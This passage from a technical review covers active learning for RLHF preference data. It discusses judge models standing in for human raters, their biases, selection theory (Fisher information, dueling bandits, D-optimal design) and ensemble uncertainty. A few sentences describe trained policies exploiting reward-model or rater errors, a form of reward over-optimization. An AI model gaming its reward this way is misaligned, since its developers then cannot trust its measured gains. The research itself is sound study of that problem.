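The survey also collected details of 33 recent projects in which people did the labelling. Respondents called 91% of the projects successful but considered active learning effective in only 67%. Most (28 of 33) would use it again. Uncertainty was the most common basis for selection. It has a poor record on text generation, but most of the projects used small models such as BERT, which people typically use to classify text rather than generate it. Only two projects used a model with a billion parameters or more. These opinions are hard to check, since a team that labels its data only once doesn't find out how well a random sample would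 have done.

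## Since 2023: Simulating the human rater with a model

Each selection rule picks different queries, and stored labels don't cover responses that a policy has just written. To avoid paying people for new labels each time, researchers have used judge models, which are language models or reward models that compare responses in place of people.

If a judge model only has to supply labels, it should pick the response that most people would pick. To predict what would happen with human raters, it must also produce split opinions about as often as people do, and on the same queries. It must reproduce people's systematic errors too, such as favoring long answers, because a policy trained on human comparisons will learn to exploit them.

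### Thirteen judges and a coin

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator for the whole RLHF process. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example responses and had it write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. They labelled the pairs as follows:

1. They set up 13 judges, using GPT-4 for five, ChatGPT for four and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, for the other four. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they contained. One told GPT-4 to prefer long responses and another told it to prefer short ones.
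2. The program varied the judge and showed the two responses in random order, because the judges tended to favor whichever came first.
3. For training labels, the program replaced half of the judgements with coin flips. Half of those flips match the judge anyway, so this reverses 25% of the labels.

The simulator's labels cost $12 per 1,000 without the coin flips and $6 with them, because labels chosen by coin flip cost nothing. Crowdworkers' labels cost $300 per 1,000. At these prices, the 82,000 labels that Gleave and Irving's experiment would have needed from people would cost about $25,000 from crowdworkers and $500 from the simulator with coin flips.

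Without the coin flips, the judges matched the majority of three human raters on 65% of pairs, and another human rater matched that majority on 66%. One of the GPT-4 prompts matched it on 68%, so a single judge might seem good enough.

But a single judge was far too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source. Labels from people differed 35% of the time, while labels from a single GPT-4 prompt differed only 10% of the time. The rate was 26% for the 13 judges, and 43% when the coin flips were added.

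This affected training results. With human labels, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued, which is the over-optimization Gao's team had measured. The noisy simulator's labels reproduced the decline, but labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not. A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that best-of-n sampling with 1,024 responses was much better than reinforcement learning, although human raters favored reinforcement learning.

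Most of the effect came from reversing labels at random. The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and kept the lowest rate that produced over-optimization. Because they tuned the simulator to show over-optimization, its presence is not independent evidence that the simulator is realistic.

### Ranking methods with and without people

A better test is whether the simulator ranks training methods as people do. Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated models with simulated feedback, then repeated the process with human feedback. The table gives each model's win rate against Davinci003.

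| Training method | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on best-of-n responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the fourth and fifth methods, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Fewer than 1% of random orderings would agree this closely. The paper's headline correlation of 0.98 also includes models that the researchers didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. These models differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly.

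This is good evidence that the simulator can compare training methods, but the methods that learned from comparisons all used the same pairs. Selection rules would each send it different pairs. The simulator could therefore rank training methods correctly and still rank a selection rule too high if that rule picks the pairs on which simulated and human judgments differ most.

The simulated preferences resembled people's in some ways. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated raters preferred it 64% of the time. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%.

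Realistic noise in the simulated labels made them worse for training models. In human evaluations, a policy trained on the noisy labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% it won before that training. A policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%. A developer who needs labels may therefore need a different judge from a researcher who wants to predict the effect of human labels.

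### Scores for separate criteria

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to provide labels for training, so they tried to make the judge as consistent as possible. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four responses together so that it would apply one standard, and required a reason for every score. A response's overall score is the average of its four scores, and the response with the higher overall score wins the comparison.

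They also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score. Reward models trained on the separate criteria were more accurate than those trained on the overall scores on one set of human comparisons, about 65% compared with 62%, and about equally accurate on the other three. But GPT-4 saw the responses together when it judged the separate criteria and one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the improvement may have come from seeing them together.

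Three students then compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. It agreed with the students' majority 68.6% of the time. On some prompts, the students called ties 17.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for Claude 3 Sonnet, a second judge.

Melikidze and colleagues used the same four criteria to compare selection rules, with a newer judge, Qwen 3 235B. Instead of taking the score it wrote, they used the probability it gave to each possible score:

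score = 1 × p1 + 2 × p2 + 3 × p3 + 4 × p4 + 5 × p5.

If the judge gives 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the weighted average is 4.4. This preserves some of the judge's uncertainty, but only if the judge answers immediately. When the researchers let it reason first, on 88.4% of prompts it put all its probability on a single score for every criterion and both responses. Without reasoning there were no ties, so a response scoring 4.71 beats one scoring 4.70, and the label leaves out the judge's uncertainty. These labels agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time on a standard test.

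### Reward models as raters

A reward model trained on human comparisons can also replace the human rater. It takes little compute to run and gives a probability for each choice. Gleave and Irving's "oracle" and the gold reward model in Gao's experiments were both simulators of this kind, and later researchers built one on Google's Gemini.

Training a judge model on human choices seems to help it predict them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judges on responses that contained advertising. A judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, predicted people's choices better than a majority vote of eight judges without that training. The eight often agreed, so adding more judges did not necessarily add independent opinions.

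Even so, a reward model that predicts preferences well can be a poor source of labels. In early experiments by Melikidze's team, one reward model scored higher than their judge on a standard test of reward models, but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse. A policy may learn the reward model's errors, including those the test doesn't cover.

### Length, position and the judge's own style

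The models used as judges in 2023 favored long responses, the first response shown, and their own output. Newer evaluations show that these biases now vary widely between models.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer responses among 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot conversations, though it warns that the result may not hold for other instructions and tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favored longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. All five usually chose the longer response when it was more complete. Among judges that also handle images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that padding a response with extra words had more influence than changing the order.

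*Whose Gold?* (2026) showed three open models the same response pairs from MultiPref in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict 44.6% of the time for the worst judge and 23.7% for the best. *Reliability without Validity* reports much smaller effects in leading commercial models. Randomizing the order stops position bias from favoring either response, but the label then depends partly on chance.

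*The judge's own style.* *MM-JudgeBias* found that models tended to give their own outputs higher scores. This is hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own text simply because the text is better. In *Judging the Judges*, judges did not consistently favor models from their own family.

Model judges can also agree with some groups of people more than others. The three models in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the majority of experts. The paper suggests that the models' makers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but it could not check this.

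Noisy human labels are not always the reason judge models disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so inconsistency among them could hardly explain why two judge models gave different scores.

### How judges behave when people disagree

For research on selection, the most important failing of judge models is misplaced confidence. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked people and a judge model which of two stories was more like a third. The judge usually reported the highest confidence. In those cases, it agreed with people 94.6% to 97.0% of the time when the people were also confident, but only 66.7% of the time when they were least sure. The judge gave its top confidence rating to only 69 sets of stories, and the question was about similarity rather than quality,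 so the exact figures may not apply to preferences.

A judge's probabilities contain only a little information about human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's scores with the spread of several raters' scores. The correlation was weak for helpfulness and correctness, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

Part of the problem may be that researchers force the judge to choose. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, and the models became less certain as agreement among three human annotators fell. A simulator with this option might better reproduce people's hesitation, but the study used legal texts, and the usual RLHF comparison has no third answer.

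Judges are also less accurate on divisive examples. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the examples. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the most common label 80% of the time when three or four people had chosen it, and 75.5% when only two had.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

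Judges have improved considerably since *AlpacaFarm* and *UltraFeedback*, so GPT-4's agreement rates are now mainly of historical interest. *Reliability without Validity* reports results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.309, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. But a judge that is good at spotting wrong answers may still disagree with people about which of two acceptable answers is better.

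A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret for preferences, because people don't agree perfectly either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed leaving out each rater in turn and checking whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that rater does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

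This procedure needs the same people to label every example, which is rarely possible in large collections of comparisons. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement:

1. Draw a random sample of examples, with three human labels for each, and measure how well the labels agree.
2. Replace one label on each example with the model's and measure agreement again.
3. Repeat this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the original human disagreement.

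On MultiPref, for example, human agreement was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement was therefore 0.72, and the allowed drop in agreement was about 0.07. Replacing one rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33. Replacing the rater with either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it slightly, to 0.24, and with Llama 3.1 8B it fell to 0.12, a much larger drop than allowed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on persuasiveness or loneliness.

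When agreement between people is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass the test, so the researchers recommend using it only when agreement is 0.2 or above. MultiPref meets that threshold, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs do not.

In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the model raised agreement. That helps when the aim is to get clean labels, but it is a fault in a simulator because the simulated raters would agree more than real ones. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. Research on selection needs this version, though even if a model passes, its simulated raters could disagree on the wrong examples.

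### The case for using judges anyway

Human raters are an imperfect standard. Calderon and colleagues point out that they get tired and misread guidelines, and the 2019 raters rewarded copied sentences. A model judge can apply the same instructions to 100,000 pairs in an afternoon, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment exactly.

Model judges do particularly well on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judge decided whether responses broke a specific rule. They agreed 86.7% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

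One judgement from a good model can also replace several human ones. If each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of three does so 78% of the time, so a model judge that is right 78% of the time is as accurate as three raters voting. This is a strong argument for using model judges to produce labels, at least on clear cases, but a weaker one for using them to decide which selection rule would work best with people. Some developers now use human raters only for the doubtful cases.

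### A firm label on a near-tie

Suppose the learner has no idea which of two responses is better. The better response leads by 0.2 points in a near-tie and by 3 in a clear case. The formula from Houlsby and colleagues gives the amount of information the learner can expect from one label, which depends on who provides the label.

| Source of the label | Near-tie | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| People who follow Bradley-Terry | 0.007 bits | 0.72 bits |
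| A judge that always picks the response it scores higher | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same judge with 25% of labels reversed | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |

When people judge, the clear case is about 100 times as informative as the near-tie, because they pick the better response in the near-tie only 55% of the time. With a noise-free judge, the two are equally informative. Reversing 25% of the labels makes both less informative by the same amount. *AlpacaFarm*'s coin flips add roughly the right amount of disagreement, but unlike human disagreement, it isn't concentrated on close pairs. Its 13 judges probably disagree more on close pairs, which would partly correct this.

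A rule that selects examples with predictions near 50% will pick many near-ties. A noise-free simulated judge gives each near-tie a definite answer that the learner can learn to predict. People's answers to the same queries would be mostly random. The simulation can therefore make ambiguous queries look useful when they would waste a human labeling budget.

The judge's definite answer may also reflect only a slight preference for one style. Learning that preference counts as an improvement if the same judge evaluates the finished policy, but human raters may find the policy no better.

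*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with a selection rule during DPO training, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. With DeBERTa, a weak reward model, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by over 10 points. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, win rates were mostly between 50% and 60%, and the two methods hardly differed. With GPT-5 mini as the judge of harmlessness, random sampling gave higher win rates, but the selection rule better preserved general abilities. These findings are evidence that results depend on the judge. They don't test the near-tie problem, because the selection rule favors pairs with a large predicted gap.

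Rules that choose close pairs can fail even when the labels are noise-free. Two rules in Melikidze's experiments often paired two strong responses, and both produced worse policies than random sampling even though the judge never declared a tie. The researchers tested the policies on separate benchmarks, where learning the judge's minor preferences would do little to raise scores.

The remedy is to draw each label at random, with a probability that depends on the quality gap, as Gleave and Irving's oracle did. Setting realistic probabilities requires several human labels per query for at least a sample of the queries. *BayesJudge* (2026) offers a way to use such labels. Its statistical model separately estimates how ambiguous each comparison is, how each rater tends to err, and how much the order of the responses matters. A simulator built on these estimates could produce labels that vary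 on close pairs and are consistent on clear ones.

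## Since 2023: What theory says about which comparisons to collect

Experiments on text have given conflicting results. Since 2023 researchers have also proved how quickly a learner's errors must shrink under a given selection rule. The proofs need strong assumptions about raters and rewards, and the resulting rules differ over whether close comparisons are worth collecting.

### The contextual dueling bandit

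In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only the result of that pick. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options and sees only which one wins. The problem is contextual if the best option depends on the situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x, the options are responses, and a rater decides which of two responses, y1 or y2, wins. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the rater picks y1 with the Bradley-Terry probability p, which depends on r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

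A policy π gives a response π(x) to each prompt. If y* is the best possible response, the policy's loss on that prompt is

r(x, y*) − r(x, π(x)).

When prompts arrive one at a time and the learner has to answer each one, researchers measure regret, the total loss over all rounds. If the learner can instead collect comparisons before anyone uses it, it can also choose the prompts, and only the finished policy's losses count. Researchers then often measure the worst-case gap, the policy's largest loss on any prompt. A policy that is perfect on 999 of 1,000 prompts and loses 5 points on the last has a worst-case gap of 5 but an average loss of 0.005.

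Most of the proofs also assume a linear reward. A fixed program, typically a language model without its final layer, turns each prompt and response into d numbers called features, φ(x, y). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights θ. Learning what raters prefer then means estimating θ. The difference in reward between two responses is θ·z, where z = φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2) is the difference in their features.

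### The information in one comparison

Take a single feature first. As θ changes, the usual −log penalty for a comparison has a slope of (p − 1)z if the rater picks y1 and pz if the rater picks y2. In both cases the slope itself changes at the rate

p(1 − p)z².

This curvature is the Fisher information. The more sharply the penalty curves, the fewer values of θ remain plausible. If the information from all labels adds up to I, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√I. With several features, z² becomes the outer product zzᵀ, a table of the products of every two entries of z. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents Fisher information as a central tool for choosing comparisons.

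The table below assumes one feature with a true weight of 1.39. The last column gives the number of such comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1.

| Difference in the feature | Chance that the rater picks the better response | Information | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 0.0098 | 10,200 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.16 | 625 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.22 | 450 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.062 | 1,600 |

The first row, a near-tie between nearly identical texts, is about 16 times less informative than the second. Even if raters split exactly 50–50, the information would be only 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01. The last row is also uninformative, but because the answer is almost certain in advance. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

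But two responses can be close in quality and still be very different texts. Suppose raters care equally about accuracy and brevity, and one response is a point more accurate while the other is a point briefer. The predicted probability is 50%, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25, and the entries of z are large. Labels on this pair show how raters trade accuracy against brevity. The near-tie in the earlier example carried only 0.007 bits because the gap was already known to be small.

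### Choosing the prompts as well

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to analyze a learner that chooses its own prompts. Its method estimates each response's chance of beating a random response to the same prompt, with an upper and a lower limit. For each prompt, it finds the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit among its responses, say 0.9 and 0.6, and it selects the prompt with the largest gap between the two. The rater then compares that prompt's response with the highest upper limit to a random one.

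When the reward is linear, the worst-case gap provably falls roughly in proportion to d/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. Collecting four times as many labels therefore halves the bound on the gap. The proof also covers some non-linear rewards, but it assumes that the reward and the chance of beating a random response are both smooth in the same mathematical sense.

In a simulation with 500 labels, the method had the lowest median and maximum regret of the three that Mehta and colleagues compared. For language models, they had to draw the opposing response from the starting model instead of at random, since almost any sentence beats a random string of words. They estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network. They trained three models on four datasets, in eight combinations. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the results. They report improvements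 of over 13% relative to random selection, mostly late in training, but they could run only a few repeats and call the results somewhat noisy.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, object to the random opponent because a rater will nearly always reject it, so the label adds little information. They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each and two features. On every prompt but one, z is (1, 0), and on the odd one it is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights make the first response better by the same amount on every prompt. If the label budget T is far smaller than N, a random sample will probably miss the odd prompt. The learner then puts all the weight on the first feature and chooses the wrong response to the odd prompt.

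With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the worst-case gap is 9.2 points. But the average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001 points, so random sampling does extremely well by that measure. How much the result matters therefore depends on what the rare prompts are about, since a developer could accept one bad answer in 10,000 about an obscure verse form but perhaps not one about an overdose.

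The rule that Das and colleagues propose would query the odd prompt by its second comparison. Let H be the information collected so far, plus a small constant. The rule picks the prompt and the two responses with the largest value of

width = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

which measures how uncertain the learner still is about the difference in reward. With one feature, the width is simply the size of z divided by √H. After a label on an ordinary prompt, the second feature is still unexplored, so the odd prompt has the larger width.

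Under this rule, the worst-case gap shrinks in proportion to √κ/√T, where κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most one-sided comparison possible. The bound from Mehta's team grows with κ itself. If rewards differ by at most 3 points, κ is about 22 and √κ is about 4.7. The 2025 conference version of *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* adds a proof that, for one family of problems, the gap can't shrink faster than d/√T. The rule is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case, apart from κ and logarithmic factors.

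Das and colleagues tested a simplified version on film reviews, where a program labelled the more positive text as better. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the labels won 60% of its comparisons against one trained with a random 40%. The method needed far fewer labels in this test, but positive sentiment is a much simpler preference than the ones raters apply to general requests.

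In a second test, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the policy again won 60% of comparisons, with 2,000 labels for each method. The researchers had filled more than half of the training pool with pairs that differed by less than a point, which makes a random sample less useful. The simplified rule also leaves p(1 − p) out of H, so its choices don't depend on the raters' answers as long as the features stay fixed. A developer could therefore select the whole batch before anyone labels it.

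### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) studies the case where the learner can't choose the prompts, only whether to request a label for each one. The learner asks the rater for a label when the width of its confidence interval exceeds a threshold, and otherwise responds without asking.

Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between a best response and any response that isn't best. Once its error is well below Δ for every pair, the learner always picks a best response, so more labels can't improve its choices. Ji and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ². Neither limit grows with the number of prompts that arrive.

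The learner has to know Δ to set the threshold, or try several values. This is awkward for free text, where some prompt will always have a second response almost as good as the best one. The limits are also very loose. With 2,000 features and a Δ of 0.1, d²/Δ² is 400 million queries, before any constants. The quantity d/√T likewise takes 400 million labels to fall to 0.1. Developers wouldn't use these figures to plan how many labels to collect for a real project, but the limits do show how the need for labels grows.

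For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* replaces the width with a much simpler measure, the size of the reward gap that a DPO policy predicts. A human labels the pair if the gap is small; otherwise the program trains on the policy's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. The proofs don't cover this version, and it shares the weakness of Gleave and Irving's "least confident" rule, since a small predicted gap may only mean that raters are divided.

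| Training method | Labels used | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected labels and pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected labels only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

The full method did slightly better than ordinary DPO with about half the labels, though Ji and colleagues summarize the result as a match. Without pseudo-labels, training on the selected comparisons did no better than stopping ordinary training early, so the advantage seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than from choosing which comparisons to label. The advantage also comes from a single test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests, the full method averaged 61.7 and ordinary DPO with all the labels averaged 62.0.

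### Spreading the labels over all the features

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses a set of comparisons together. It adds up their information tables, p(1 − p)zzᵀ, and maximizes the determinant of the total, a single number that is large only if the labels cover every direction. Suppose there are two features and all predictions are 50%. Two comparisons that differ only in the first feature give a determinant of 0, because neither provides information about the second feature. One comparison for each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625.

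Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this design to DPO in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They assume that the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in its features, apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The information in a comparison is then the same as before, multiplied by β², where β is the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the comparison that raises the determinant most. This rule is nearly the same as the one from Das's team, but it also multiplies each candidate's squared width by p(1 − p), so it avoids pairs with an obvious winner.

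Kveton and colleagues proved that after n labels the largest error in the predicted log-odds, over the whole pool, is at most of order d/√n. An error of 0.4 in the log-odds changes a predicted probability by at most 0.1. The proof allows only one label per prompt, as in most real projects, but it assumes that the pool is diverse enough. To save computation, they retrain only when the number of labels reaches a power of two, and consider 256 random candidates at each step. They report good results on language models and on policies that fit the theory exactly.

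Shen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, testing eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs for existing reward models to label. They then checked how well the reward model trained on these labels ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. Over five repeats, D-optimal design on the features from the reward model's last layer gave the best and most stable results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better.

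The published version, *Active Reward Modeling*, also recommends comparing responses to different prompts. These pairs add information that comparisons within one prompt lack, and in the experiments they improved results for all the rules. A reward model can score any two texts, but a person would struggle to say whether a poem about autumn is better than an explanation of a tax form, so human labels on such pairs could be much noisier.

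### Near-ties, when every pair has to come out right

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead aims for a reward model that predicts the better response in every pair in the pool. The worst-case gap depends only on the response the policy chooses, so it doesn't measure whether the reward model ranks the second-best response above the third. Training a policy on the reward model's scores may require that finer ranking.

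For this goal, a wide margin of error doesn't always matter. Suppose the learner estimates that one pair differs by 2 points, give or take 1.5, and another by 0.1, give or take 0.5. The width rule would query the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead subtract the estimated gap from the margin of error and query the pair with the highest result. Here they would query the second pair, which scores 0.4, while the first scores −0.5.

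Their main theoretical example has d pairs, each depending on its own feature. All but one have a gap of 1 point, and the last has a small gap, ε. Finding every winner takes on the order of d/ε² labels if they are spread evenly, and d + 1/ε² under their rule. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that means 10,000 labels and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also designed a second, more complicated algorithm and proved an upper limit on the number of labels it needs. The limit depends on the size of the gaps within the pairs, so an easy pool needs fewer labels. No method can use many fewer labels than the leading term of this limit, up to a factor that grows with the widest gap. For the proof to work, the algorithm has to label all the comparisons it has chosen a second time, which doubles the number of labels in that stage.

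This preference for near-ties is compatible with the information formula. If two texts become five times more alike in every feature, their estimated gap, its margin of error and the pair's priority all shrink by a factor of five. The rule therefore favors dissimilar texts with a small estimated gap, such as the accurate response and the brief one.

It may not be worth identifying the better response in every pair. If only labels on the pair itself are informative, it takes about 390 independent raters to distinguish a gap of 0.2 points from a tie with 95% confidence, yet a policy that picks the wrong response loses only 0.2 points. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy, and some experiments on policy training favor pairs with wide gaps instead.

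They tested their simple rule on Anthropic's data, using the recorded human choices and features from a fixed language model. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out choices more accurately than five other rules, including random sampling and D-optimal design. It also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance and the advantage over D-optimal design was small. In an artificial test of the second algorithm, 40 of the 100 pairs were near-ties that all depended on the same combination of features. Choosing the pairs with the closest predictions did worst, because it kept querying those 40 and learned little about the rest.

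### When the assumptions fail

The proofs for linear rewards assume that the features are fixed and complete. Training a whole language model changes its features, so a pair that looked redundant at the start may not be later. Features can also miss what raters care about. Two medical answers that differ only in a dose, 5 mg or 50 mg, may have almost identical features, so the formula assigns the comparison almost no information even though a doctor's label on it would be very valuable. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features. *ActiveDPO* (2026) derives a selection rule for non-linear rewards, but any such rule for a large network still needs a good estimate of what the network hasn't learned.

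A single reward for each response also cannot represent lasting differences in taste among raters. Suppose half the raters give brevity a weight of 2 and the other half −2. On a pair that differs by one point in brevity, the first group picks the shorter response 88% of the time and the second group 12%. Together they split 50–50, so the learner estimates a weight of 0. Each label counts as 0.25 units of information, so after 400 labels the standard error is only 0.1. The estimate is then precise but fits neither group, and a rule that favors predictions near 50% might keep selecting such pairs. Zhang and colleagues found strongly opposed preferences of this kind in real comparisons.

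The Bradley-Terry formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes on obvious pairs. If they answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information in the last row of the first table falls from 0.062 to 0.004. The third row falls from 0.22 to 0.11, slightly below the second row's new value of 0.12. Random answers therefore make pairs with wide gaps less informative and shift the best choice toward closer pairs.

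Finally, the error estimates assume that labels are independent once the learner has chosen the pairs, but real labels come in groups from the same people. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the correlation between any two of a rater's errors is 0.1, then 5,000 labels estimate an average only about as precisely as 850 independent ones. If all raters share a bias, such as trusting an authoritative tone, more labels won't remove it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that delays and unreliable answers may be why many studies use simulated feedback. Simulated feedback can also remove the dependence between labels that the proofs ignore.

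## Since 2024: Choosing responses by the reward model's uncertainty

To choose queries by epistemic uncertainty, a program must estimate what its reward model has not yet learned. The ensembles that Gleave and Irving tried in 2022 gave poor estimates, probably because their members were too alike. Several teams have since built ensembles whose members stay different, and report needing fewer labels as a result. In the largest experiment, at Google DeepMind in 2026, a program chose its queries this way and updated the policy as the labels came in. It needed less than a tenth as many labels as ordinary RLHF.

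### Keeping the members of an ensemble apart

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a way to keep ensemble members different from one another in reinforcement learning. Each member adds the outputs of two networks. One learns from the data as usual, and the other, called a prior network, has random weights that never change.

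In this invented example, two members score two responses. Each sum gives the prior network's output first and the trainable network's output second.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Unlike the training data | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7 |

Training makes the sums fit the data, so the members' predictions agree for the first response. The trainable networks haven't been trained to cancel the random outputs for the second response, so the predictions for it still differ. For simple linear models, Osband and colleagues prove that this method, with some noise added to the training labels, gives exactly the spread of predictions that Bayes' rule requires. They also prove a weakness of dropout, which Mehta's team used to estimate uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network. At a fixed dropout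 rate, the spread of predictions is the same whether the network trains on one copy of a dataset or a thousand.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gave a general definition that covers such ensembles. An epistemic neural network takes a randomly drawn index z as well as the text or image, and its predictions can change with z. In an ensemble, z is the number of the member that makes the prediction. Suppose that, averaged over z, the network gives even odds that a person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If it predicts 50% for every z, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If it predicts rabbit with 100% probability for half the values of z and duck with 100% probability for the other half, the uncertainty is epistemic, and one label will show which prediction is right.

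Training 100 copies of a large language model would take far too much computation. Instead, many small networks, called heads, can share one large network, called the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each head turns those numbers into a score, so the step that takes the most computation happens only once. In a test on photographs, Osband and colleagues attached a single small network that takes z and the backbone's output as inputs. The resulting model represented uncertainty better than an ensemble of 100 full networks and was smaller than two of those networks together.

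Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, responded directly to the failed ensembles. Irving was an author of both papers. The researchers attached the same kind of small network to BERT and tested it on standard language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At each step the program drew 40 examples and trained on the four whose predictions varied most with z. On average, it needed half the labels to match a carefully tuned model that had trained on all of them. The same network did much worse with randomly chosen examples, so the reduction in labels came from the selection.

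Ordinary ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed in these experiments, though they took more computation. Ensembles of fine-tuned language models can therefore help choose which examples to label, at least on tasks with an answer key, where labels are much less noisy than comparisons of summaries.

### Double Thompson sampling

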